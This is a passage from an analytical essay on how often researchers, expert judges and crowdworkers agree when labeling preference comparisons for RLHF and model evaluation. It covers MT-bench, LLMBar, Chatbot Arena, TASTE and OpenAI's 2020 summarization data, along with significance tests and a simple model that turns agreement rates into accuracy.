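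One of the surveys they cite, *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), does list agreement between annotators and agreement between annotators and experts as separate criteria for screening labelers. But it mistakenly lists a master's degree as a requirement for Anthropic's crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues had invited "master-qualified" workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a status Amazon gives to workers with a good record on the site.

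A 63% agreement rate implies different accuracy for crowdworkers depending on whether they are compared with researchers or with one another. Suppose, for simplicity, that every comparison has a right answer and that crowdworkers make mistakes independently. If researchers are always right, a crowdworker who agrees with them 63% of the time is right 63% of the time. Two such crowdworkers will agree on 0.63² + 0.37² = 53% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. But if 63% is the agreement rate between two crowdworkers, as Lodoen and Orchard say, each of them is right about 75% of the time.

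Crowdworkers also share habits, so they could agree with one another much more than 53% of the time. If two crowdworkers agree on only 53% of comparisons, their mistakes are mostly random, and a team can improve its labels by having several people judge each comparison and taking the majority. If they agree on 85% but match researchers on only 63%, a majority vote will mostly repeat the shared habits, and the team would do better to rewrite its instructions or reconsider its own standard.

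## How often have researchers agreed in studies published since 2023?

Most agreement rates published since 2023 come from evaluation data, collected to compare finished models or to check whether a language model could replace human judges. OpenAI's 73% from 2020 came from the kind of comparisons used to train a reward model, and both summaries in each pair came from the same model. Evaluations usually compare different models, and one is often plainly better, so we would expect people to agree more often.

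The newer papers also use "expert" often and in several senses. Only three of the papers below report how often two of their own authors agreed. In the others, the experts are graduate students or recruited specialists, who may have had no part in designing the task.

### Authors who judged the same comparisons

Zhou and colleagues tested their model, LIMA, by having crowdworkers compare its answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. To measure agreement, crowdworkers and authors labeled the same 50 comparisons. Agreement was 78% between two authors, 81% between an author and a crowdworker, and 82% between two crowdworkers, with half credit given when only one of the two people called a tie.

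The authors' rate is the lowest of the three, but this is weak evidence that they agree less often than crowdworkers. With 50 comparisons, the standard error could be as high as 6 points. The team also kept only the crowdworkers with the highest agreement scores on a screening task, which probably raised their 82% agreement rate.

The instructions on the labeling screen were to imagine that you needed help with the question yourself, and to pick the answer that best satisfied your needs. That wording leaves room for personal taste, so 78% agreement is fairly good. It corresponds to a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56 if the authors chose a tie no more than a third of the time.

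The second paper is about MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to compare six models, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. In their main results, which exclude their own votes, human labelers agreed on the first turn 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third answer and 81% of the time without ties. An appendix covers the authors' first-turn votes, on which two authors agreed 69% of the time with ties and 87% without.

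*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest rate of agreement, 94%. The paper introduces LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which of two outputs follows an instruction. Two authors each judged the same 80 comparisons. Neither had helped to assemble the benchmark, so they didn't already know the intended answers.

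| Comparisons | Count for two authors | Ties | Two authors | An author and another judge | Two other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 50 | Half credit | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| MT-bench, first turn | 49 | Third answer | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| MT-bench, first turn | 31 | Excluded | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| MT-bench, second turn | 49 | Third answer | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| MT-bench, second turn | 31 | Excluded | 87% | 86% | 82% |
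| LLMBar | 80 | No tie option | 94% | not given | not given |

The other judges are crowdworkers for LIMA and mostly graduate students for MT-bench.

MT-bench is the only one of these papers in which authors agreed with one another more often than the other judges did, but its authors' rates are based on very few votes. An 87% rate from 31 votes means about 27 agreements and 4 disagreements. If two of those agreements had been disagreements, the rate would have been 81%, the same as the graduate students' rate on the first turn.

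Some indirect evidence suggests that the MT-bench authors really were more consistent than the other judges. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with an author on 92% of 201 first-turn comparisons and with one of the other judges on 85% of 859. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But on the second turn, the gap shrank to 88% against 85%. The authors may also have judged easier comparisons.

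All three papers report higher author agreement than OpenAI's 73%, and easier material is a likely reason. In the MT-bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Agreement between two people would probably follow the same pattern. The 87% is therefore a poor guide to how often the same authors would agree on two answers from one model, a comparison that reward models often have to learn from.

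### Why LLMBar's authors agreed on 94%

Zeng and colleagues thought that many comparisons in earlier benchmarks had no right answer and that their labels reflected only personal taste, such as preferring longer answers. They designed LLMBar to test only whether an output follows the instruction, and aimed to include only comparisons in which one output is objectively better.

LLMBar has 419 comparisons, 100 of which come from existing datasets. The team checked each comparison it took from those datasets by hand, and edited it or threw it out if neither output was objectively better or the existing label was wrong.

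The other 319 comparisons are meant to mislead. For the largest group, the team took an instruction and found a similar one that asked for something different. They paired a weaker model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger-sounding answer to the similar one, so the more polished answer was the wrong one. The team then ran ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate comparison, dropped those the judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand for a clear answer.

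The two authors agreed on 18 of 20 ordinary comparisons (90%) and 57 of 60 misleading ones (95%). With a plain prompt, the 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the ordinary comparisons but only 73.1% of the misleading ones.

The selection of comparisons can change the agreement rate a lot. Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset have a clear answer, and two people agree on 95% of those. The other half are a matter of taste, and they agree on 50%. Their overall rate is 72.5%, close to OpenAI's in 2020. Removing the second half raises the rate to 95%, even though their labels for the remaining comparisons haven't changed.

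The 94% agreement rate is good evidence that LLMBar's labels are reliable. It doesn't measure how often the authors would agree on ordinary outputs, because they tried to remove the comparisons they would have disagreed about.

Zeng and colleagues overstate the gap between LLMBar and MT-bench, which is closer to 7 to 13 points than 31. They compare their 94% agreement with MT-bench's 63% and give 50% as the rate for random guessing, but the 63% counts a tie as a third answer, so guessing would give 33%. Zeng and colleagues had to choose one of two outputs when they labeled LLMBar, so the closest MT-bench rates are the ones without ties, which are 81% for the graduate students and 87% for the researchers who created MT-bench.

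### Graduate students as experts

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had a special claim to set the standard because they had decided what a good summary was. Zheng and colleagues used "expert" more loosely, counting their 58 judges as experts because most were graduate students and therefore "more skilled than average crowd workers". The judges, who came from more than ten universities and earned $20 for 20 questions, had a general education and some written guidance but hadn't designed the task.

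*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website of the same name, where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. To check the votes, two graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, served as experts and rejudged 160 of these contests, called battles, from two pairings of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent 3 to 5 minutes on each battle, and this time was their main advantage over the site's users.

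| Who made the two choices | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| A user and the first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| A user and the second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |

There is no rate for two users because only the person who asked the question voted on it.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions that have no single right answer. They think users matched the experts less often mainly because users made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is plausible because the experts had instructions to look for such errors, and most users probably just read the answers and voted.

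The explanation fits the comparisons against Llama-2-13B better than those against GPT-3.5-Turbo. If both experts caught errors that users missed, they should agree with each other more than either agrees with users. They did for Llama-2-13B, by at least 12 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed more often with users (83.1%) than with the other expert (79.4%). That difference is small enough to be chance, but the GPT-3.5-Turbo results provide no evidence that fact-checking brought the experts closer together.

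The choice of models also explains much of the experts' high agreement. GPT-4-Turbo was by far the strongest of the three, and the first expert scored it as winning 89.4% of its battles with Llama-2-13B. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading either answer would have matched that expert about 89% of the time, almost as often as the second expert did after reading them (89.8%).

Estimating chance agreement from the experts' win rates gives a kappa of about 0.51 for the 89.8% agreement rate and about 0.16 for the 79.4% rate. These figures are rough because they depend on how the paper counted ties. They also understate the experts' agreement, since GPT-4-Turbo probably did give the better answer most of the time. But the raw rates are weak evidence that the two experts could agree on the battles where it didn't.

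VisionArena extended the website to questions about images, and its experts saw a wider mix of models. Chou and colleagues had four PhD students label 516 battles, taking five from each pairing of models. Three experts labeled the same 100 battles. They agreed with one another 77% of the time when ties were excluded and 59% when a tie counted as a third answer. Users agreed with experts 72% and 56% of the time on the same two measures. With 100 battles, the differences of 5 and 3 points could easily be due to chance.

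This level of disagreement may not matter much when the goal is to rank models. Chou and colleagues scored the models once from the experts' labels and once from users' votes, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Disagreements over single battles partly cancel out when each model takes part in many. A reward model's task is harder because it must score individual outputs.

### Specialists judging research proposals

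*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It reports that recruited researchers in that field were 77% accurate on 92 comparisons, against 60% for the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The comparisons are evaluation data, and the 77% isn't an ordinary agreement rate.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

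Each of the benchmark's gold labels comes from a single researcher. If a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored two proposals at least 2 points apart, the higher-scoring proposal became the right answer. The two proposals could answer different research questions. The team capped how often any proposal could appear, which cut the number of comparisons from 166 to 92. One researcher supplied 38 of the remaining gold labels.

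Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team measured human accuracy by combining different people's scores. For each proposal, they randomly drew one score from the two researchers who had judged it but hadn't discussed it with the person who provided the gold label. The proposal with the higher score counted as the human choice.

For example, suppose the gold label favors proposal A over proposal B. The two other researchers who read A gave it 4 and 2, and the two who read B gave it 3 and 1. A scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an A score with a B score, so people match the gold label 75% of the time on this comparison. The average over the benchmark was 77%. Seven of the 92 comparisons dropped out because the scores tied.

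Baig and colleagues think the method slightly understates agreement, because one researcher may give a 3 where another would give a 4. When they used only comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, the rate was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 comparisons met that condition. The estimate also depends on which comparisons the cap removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team varied that choice at random.

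The researchers agreed far less before the team selected the comparisons. These rates are for proposals that answered the same research question, and they compare one researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
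| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least 2 points apart | 83% |

The top two rates are about what guessing would give. After discussion, agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It fell from 56% to 46% for weak confidence and from 49% to 42% for medium confidence. The last row is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. The 77% is for a set from which the team had removed most of the doubtful cases, much like LLMBar's 94%. TASTE, though, filtered by one person's confidence, and other researchers may still disagree with someone who is confident.

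These researchers knew far more about their subject than most paid labelers would, but their agreement still started at 53%. Their expertise evidently didn't give them a shared idea of what makes a good proposal. The 77% accuracy measures only how often predictions matched another researcher's preference, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

### Rates from training data

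Figures on agreement between researchers or experts are harder to find for training data, partly because few datasets include the individual labels needed to measure it. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how different groups of annotators disagree, found few preference datasets that had several people label the same comparison and kept each person's label. For instance, PRISM assigned each conversation to one participant, and HelpSteer2 released only combined scores.

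MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, is an exception. Its 10,461 comparisons of outputs from six models are enough to train a reward model. Two screened crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. The scale may explain part of why this is so much higher than the disagreement in evaluation data, since five points give people more ways to differ. For example, two experts who pick the same output but differ on how much better it is may count as disagreeing. With five equally likely answers, guessing would produce 20% agreement, or 36% if the answers were merged into A, B and tie.

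Other recent rates are closer to those from 2020 to 2022. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement between experts comparing long research reports. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 random samples. Neither figure is directly comparable to OpenAI's 73%, because these experts and annotators may not have designed the task.

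A project from November 2026 provides an indirect measure for two PhD researchers. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, set out to train models that propose research ideas to suit one person's taste. The two researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a five-point scale from dislike to like. The team trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, then tested how often it put two ideas in the order that a given researcher preferred, leaving out pairs that the researcher had rated equally:

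| Whose preferences the model had to predict | Trained on that researcher's ratings | Trained on the other researcher's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% |

A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences almost as well as the first's, so the two seem to share many preferences. Gu and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings by three language models, but these correctly predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time.

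However, the 75% doesn't directly measure how often the two researchers agree with each other. The reward model's own mistakes lower the figure, but the model also smooths out some errors in the ratings it learned from, which raises it, so the direct agreement rate could be higher or lower than 75%. The team could calculate that rate without collecting more labels, because both researchers rated every idea.

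## Do labelers agree with researchers as often as researchers agree with one another?

Carefully trained and screened labelers seem to agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another. Other labelers usually agree with researchers less often, sometimes much less. Seven studies report both rates. Six use comparisons of text, and the seventh, *ImageReward* (2023), trained a reward model on people's rankings of AI-generated images.

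| Study | Year | Task | Options | Ties | Two researchers | A labeler and a researcher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Happiest continuation | 4 | No tie option | 62% | 44% | +18 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Reddit summaries | 4 | No tie option | 61% | 38% | +23 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Reddit summaries | 2 | Excluded | 73% | 77% | −4 |
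| *ImageReward* | 2023 | Images for a prompt | 2, from rankings | Unclear | 71% | 65% | +6 |
| Zhou and colleagues (LIMA) | 2023 | Chat answers | 2 | Half credit | 78% | 81% | −3 |
| MT-bench, first turn | 2023 | Chat answers | 2 | Excluded | 87% | 83% | +4 |
| MT-bench, second turn | 2023 | Chat answers | 2 | Excluded | 87% | 86% | +1 |
| Chatbot Arena, against Llama-2-13B | 2024 | Chat answers | 2 | Unclear | 90% | 73% and 78% | +17 and +12 |
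| Chatbot Arena, against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2024 | Chat answers | 2 | Unclear | 79% | 74% and 83% | +6 and −4 |
| Chou and colleagues (VisionArena) | 2024 | Answers about images | 2 | Excluded | 77% | 72% | +5 |

A positive gap means researchers agreed with one another more often than labelers agreed with them. The last three rows use graduate students instead of researchers and unpaid website visitors instead of labelers. The Chatbot Arena rows have two values because the paper compares users with each of its two experts separately. When a tie counts as a third answer, the gaps become +4 and −1 for MT-bench and +3 for VisionArena.

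The 2019 rates come from that paper's appendix. Its main text gives conflicting rates, which would make the gaps 24 and 15 points. With either set of rates, researchers agree with one another clearly more often than labelers agree with researchers.

### Which gaps could be due to chance?

The gaps of 18 and 23 points are both significant at the 5% level, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Each 2019 rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7. The gaps are 2.5 and 3.3 times that.

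The Chatbot Arena gaps against Llama-2-13B also pass. Even if the experts judged only 80 battles from that pairing, the gaps of 17 and 12 points would be 2.8 and 2.1 standard errors. Every other gap between text judgments, including the one from 2020, is smaller than one standard error. The table therefore shows clear leads only for researchers.

The gap for images is harder to assess. *ImageReward* measured agreement on 778 pairs of images, but the pairs weren't independent, because they came from only 40 prompts and many came from the same person's ranking. If they had been independent, the 6-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors. The paper's margins are 11.1 points for two researchers and 8.5 for a labeler and a researcher. Those are far wider than 778 independent pairs would produce, so they probably describe how much agreement varied between people or prompts. With variation that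 large, a 6-point gap could easily depend on who took part.

### Testing the 4-point gap from 2020

Later papers often quote two agreement rates from Stiennon and colleagues (2020). Researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, where the error bars show one standard error, according to a footnote in the paper. The 4-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least 4 points in either direction would appear in more than a third of studies this size. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 5 points in favor of researchers to 13 points in favor of labelers.

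The footnote covers only error bars, not the margins printed in the text. If those margins were 95% intervals instead, the standard errors would be about 2 points and 1 point, and the gap would be 1.75 standard errors, still below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The two readings also imply different sample sizes. For *n* independent comparisons and an agreement rate *a*, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). If the margins are standard errors, the formula gives about 120 comparisons between two researchers and 440 between a labeler and a researcher. If they are 95% intervals, it gives about 470 and 1,700.

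The 2019 paper supports the smaller numbers, because its 5-point margins match the standard error for 100 comparisons. A 95% interval would have been nearly 10 points either way. Most of the 2020 authors had worked on that paper, so they probably reported standard errors too.

A 4-point gap would pass the test only if both samples were nearly five times as large, with about 590 comparisons judged by two researchers and 2,100 judged by a labeler and a researcher.

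This test treats the two rates as independent, but they may not be. The same researcher's choices could count toward both rates, so an unusual set of choices could lower both. If the errors in the two rates had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 1.2 standard errors instead of 0.9, which is still small. But a few researchers probably made all the judgments, and repeated judgments by the same people carry less information than independent ones, so the true standard errors are probably larger than the published ones.

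In rougher figures from the same paper, labelers also agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled with a lot of randomness from a single model trained on human feedback. Researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of these, and the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about as often. The easiest comparisons were between a model's summary and one written by a person. Researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of these, and the most proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 85%. The figures don't show how an average labeler compared.

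### How labelers could come out ahead

A labeler can agree with a researcher more often than another researcher does, even one who helped write the instructions. This is probably because the team chose labelers who agreed with its researchers. OpenAI's 2020 labelers learned from the researchers' answers and kept their jobs partly by matching them, but as far as we know, nobody removed a researcher for disagreeing with a colleague.

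Some teams use only labelers who have often agreed with their researchers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that supports its answers to questions with quotes from web pages. The team collected training data only from "super raters", who had matched the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a quality-assurance set. In most of the studies in the table, researchers agreed with one another less than 85% of the time. The GopherCite test may have used clearer comparisons, but a team that selects labelers this way will tend to get a high labeler-researcher agreement rate even if its own researchers often disagree with one another.

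Luck also helps some people pass a screening test. A labeler who would match the researchers on 77% of comparisons in the long run has about a 29% chance of scoring 85% or more on a test of 20 comparisons, and about a 3% chance on a test of 100. If a team reports agreement on the same comparisons it used for hiring, the rate will be too high, especially if the test was short.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied a different task, for which labelers got written rules and little else. The three authors, all PhD students, each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, working separately and without discussing difficult cases. They gave the same rules to 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models. The recent models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with one another, but the crowdworkers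 agreed with the authors substantially less often than the models did. Classifying a text isn't the same as choosing the better of two outputs, and Nakamura and colleagues expected crowdworkers to have less incentive to pay attention. Still, the result resembles the one from 2019, when labelers had short instructions and agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another.

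Labelers may also have fewer personal preferences than researchers. One researcher might care a lot about tone and another about brevity, and either preference can make them disagree about a pair. A labeler who mostly applies the written instructions doesn't add a second set of preferences, so they could agree with each researcher more often than the two researchers agree with each other.

Finally, the two rates may come from different mixtures of easy and hard comparisons. Suppose labelers and researchers are equally good, and any two people agree on 80% of easy comparisons and 65% of hard ones. If 80% of the comparisons that labelers shared with researchers were easy, the labeler-researcher rate would be 77%. If only 53% of the comparisons that two researchers judged were easy, the researcher-researcher rate would be 73%. This would reproduce the 2020 gap without any difference in skill.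 Stiennon and colleagues reduced this risk by taking both rates from pairs of summaries by the same model, but some of those pairs were still harder than others. A gap could also arise without a difference in skill if the researchers who checked the labelers' work had the most typical views on the team.

### The common-truth model

A simplified model can turn agreement rates into estimates of accuracy. In the common-truth model, every comparison has one right answer. One person finds it with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, independently of each other. If there are two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

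agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two researchers are equally accurate and agree 73% of the time, each must be right 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A labeler who agrees with them 77% of the time must be right 90% of the time, because 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.77.

Under this model, a labeler who was always right would agree with these researchers only 84% of the time, because the researchers would be wrong on the other 16%. The labelers' 77% agreement with researchers would then be fairly close to the highest rate possible.

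The 2020 training data offers a test. On part of it, enough labelers had judged the same comparisons for the team to take the majority choice of three. A single labeler agreed with researchers on 72% of these comparisons. If researchers are right 84% of the time, the formula makes each labeler right 82% of the time, which leads to two predictions:

| Pairing | Predicted agreement | Reported agreement |
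|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 71% | 72% |
| A majority of three labelers and a researcher | 78% | 77% |

For the second row, a majority of three labelers is right when at least two of them are. The probability of that is q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92% for labelers who are right 82% of the time.

Both predictions are within a point of the reported rate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the rates come from different sets of comparisons. The 73% used to estimate the researchers' accuracy comes from pairs of summaries by one model. The 72% and 77% for labelers and researchers come from the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons, while the 72% for two labelers comes from all the training data. The estimated labeler-researcher rate for all the training data is 73 ± 3%, and using that figure changes the predictions to 73% and 79%. The prediction for two labelers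 also isn't a very demanding test, because if labelers and researchers are about equally accurate, the calculation gives every pairing about the same agreement rate, and the rates used in it were already 72% and 73%.

### What a majority of three labelers adds

The rise from 72% to 77% is more informative. If everyone agreed on the clear comparisons and picked at random on the rest, taking the majority of three labelers wouldn't raise agreement with researchers, because a majority of three random picks is still random. The rise suggests that on some comparisons, one labeler misses something that researchers and most other labelers see.

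Stiennon and colleagues concluded that combining several people's labels could make the labels more reliable, but they usually collected only one per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

*ImageReward* found a larger effect. Two researchers agreed with each other 71.2% of the time. A single labeler agreed with a researcher less often (65.3%), but the majority choice of several labelers agreed with a researcher slightly more often (73.4%). The common-truth model predicts 71% for a majority of three and 75% for a majority of five, so the result is about what we would expect if labelers' mistakes were mostly independent.

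In the same results, however, labelers agreed with the majority 53.9% of the time, well below the 65.3% agreement between two labelers. This is hard to explain, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so people should match the majority more often than they match another individual. At least one of these rates may be an error.

In the MT-bench votes, the benchmark's authors agreed with the majority of judges no more often than with single judges. Excluding ties, they agreed with single judges on 83% of first-turn votes and with the majority of those judges on 76%. On the second turn, the rates were 86% and 84%. The majority figures come from only 46 and 54 votes, so they are too imprecise to rule out a gain of a few points from using a majority.

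### Where the model breaks down

Several studies also report how often two labelers agreed, which allows a harder test. If all the researchers are equally accurate, and so are all the labelers, the common-truth model fixes the labeler-researcher rate once we know the other two. In terms of kappa:

kappa (labeler and researcher) = √(kappa (two researchers) × kappa (two labelers))

The predicted labeler-researcher rate therefore always lies between the other two rates. The same formula works for four options if people's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. For LIMA, which gave half credit for some ties, the conversion is only approximate.

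| Comparisons | Two researchers | Two labelers | A labeler and a researcher, predicted | A labeler and a researcher, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, sentiment | 62% | 38% | 47% | 44% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | 61% | 46% | 52% | 38% |
| 2020, pairs from one model | 73% | 69% | 71% | 77% |
| *ImageReward* | 71% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| LIMA | 78% | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| MT-bench, first turn | 87% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
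| MT-bench, second turn | 87% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

Five of the seven predictions are within 3 points of the observed rates. The model does worst on the 2019 summaries, where labelers agreed with researchers 14 points less often than predicted. That shortfall is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. It would occur if labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers', but not if they made independent mistakes in applying the same standard. The shortfall is stronger evidence of a separate standard than the 8-point difference between the labelers' two agreement rates, and it fits the researchers' suspicion that labelers were rewarding copied text.

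The 2020 result differs from the model's prediction in the opposite direction. Labelers agreed with researchers more often than either group agreed internally, which can happen in this model only by chance. The 90% accuracy calculated above doesn't fit the data either, because two labelers who were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of comparisons, and the reported rate was 69%. Allowing some comparisons to be harder than others doesn't explain the result. If labelers and researchers struggle with the same comparisons, the prediction barely changes, and if they struggle with different ones, the predicted labeler-researcher agreement rate falls.

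Chance could explain the miss, which is about 2.1 standard errors. The labelers whose work researchers checked may also have been better than average. In that case 77% is too high for a typical labeler, and the 4-point lead over researchers would shrink or disappear if everyone judged the same comparisons.

Even where the model fits, its "right answer" may not be the better output. Suppose labelers and researchers all tend to prefer the more confident-sounding summary, which is actually better only 70% of the time. If researchers choose that summary on 84% of comparisons, and the exceptions are random, they will choose the better summary 64% of the time. A labeler who chooses it on 82% will be right 63% of the time, and a majority of three such labelers will be right 67% of the time. Every agreement rate would be the same if the more confident-sounding summary were always better, including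 the rise from 72% to 78% that the model predicts for a majority of three.

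## Why do researchers disagree?

Two researchers who wrote the same instructions can still choose different outputs, for at least four reasons. The outputs may be almost equally good, the researchers may want different things from a good output, either of them might choose differently on another day, or one may have overlooked something, such as an invented fact. Only the last is clearly a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) draws similar distinctions and uses the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid.

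No one seems to have published a measurement of how much each cause contributes to disagreement among RLHF researchers. The evidence comes from separate studies, several of which used students or paid participants.

### Close pairs

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model trained on human feedback, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one.

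The formula for training a reward model shows roughly how agreement falls when two summaries are close in quality. Suppose two people have identical preferences, and each independently picks the better summary with the probability in the formula. If the better summary scores 2 points higher, each person picks it 88% of the time, and they agree on 79% of comparisons. If it scores 1 point higher, each picks it 73% of the time, and they agree on only 61%. So agreement can drop from 80% to 65% without any difference in taste.

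Close pairs made up a large part of the training data. Adding up the sources that the paper lists for its final reward model gives these totals:

| Where the two summaries came from | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model, after reinforcement learning | 8,665 | 13% |
| One model, without reinforcement learning | 18,166 | 28% |
| Two different models or sampling methods | 9,636 | 15% |
| A model and a person | 28,242 | 44% |

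In 41% of the comparisons, both summaries came from the same source. The team chose sources without a systematic plan, picking what seemed best at the time, but there is a good reason to collect many pairs like these. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to tell apart summaries that the same model might write. If it had learned only to distinguish a model's work from a person's, it might give them all nearly the same score. As the language model improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the differences left to judge are smaller.

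Two outputs can also be close because both are bad. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their university lab relabel 160 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. All three knew RLHF well, and they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, they called both responses bad in 25% of comparisons. In one of these, the user asked for advice on robbing a neighbor's house, and both responses gave it. Anthropic's crowdworkers couldn't answer "both are bad", and Yeh and colleagues think this forced them to choose arbitrarily.

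When annotators can call a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether there is a difference at all. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators compared research ideas proposed by the paper's system with ideas from other systems. They gave the same answer 44% of the time and picked opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a side. A forced choice would have turned some of those cases into opposite picks.

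Whether a pair is hard to judge may also depend on how the team asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. The annotators compared the responses in each pair directly and, at another time, rated each response on its own. The pairs that caused large disagreements in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format.

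That conclusion may be too strong. Only two people judged each pair, so chance strongly affected which pairs showed large disagreements. Even if the same pairs were hard in both formats, the two lists of pairs with large disagreements would differ a good deal.

### Oversights

The 2020 researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another. An obvious explanation is that one of them had missed something and the other pointed it out. For example, a summary might include a claim that isn't in the post, and a reader who is shown the claim will usually accept that it is wrong.

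People sometimes miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and found that this skewed how often annotators perceived factual errors. Those annotators weren't the researchers, but nothing suggests that researchers are immune to the effect. The Chatbot Arena team also attributed much of the disagreement between its users and experts to overlooked factual errors.

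A second team, Liu, Zhong and colleagues, measured agreement before and after discussion for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can judge long research reports written by AI systems. Three PhD annotators independently ranked two, three or four reports on the same question, then met to discuss any ranking they didn't share. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The team dropped any item the annotators still couldn't agree on.

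The low starting rate isn't surprising, because the team had chosen close comparisons. Reports in the same group differed in length by no more than 10%, and language models had scored their quality within 10 or 30 points of each other on a 100-point scale, depending on the source. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 63%. If it means identical rankings, the agreement is stronger than it seems, since two people ranking four reports at random would match only once in 24 tries on average.

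Discussion may raise agreement because it corrects mistakes or because people defer to a more senior or more confident colleague, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

There is some evidence that discussion corrects mistakes rather than just leading people to defer to one another. In 2020, the majority choice of three labelers matched researchers more often than a single labeler's choice did. This required no discussion, so the improvement could not have come from deference, and it suggests that individuals make some mistakes that a discussion could fix. The annotators of DeepResearch RewardBench also left some disagreements unresolved, which would be odd if they were simply deferring to one another.

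The TASTE benchmark of research proposals is a better test, because it compared researchers with people outside their discussion. If two pairs of researchers discuss the same proposals separately and correct their mistakes, the pairs should agree more with each other afterwards. Agreement between pairs rose only on strongly held preferences, so discussion may have helped where there was a clear point to make.

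It is more plausible that discussion corrected oversights for the 2020 summaries than for research proposals. The posts were short enough to reread in a minute or two, and anyone can check whether a detail appears in one. But the jump to 95% agreement probably overstates the share of disagreements that began as oversights. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how often they agreed on the same comparisons before discussing them, and at least some of the gain could come from researchers deferring to each other. One test would be to have two pairs of researchers discuss the same summaries separately and then compare their choices, but the paper doesn't describe one.

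### Inconsistency within one person

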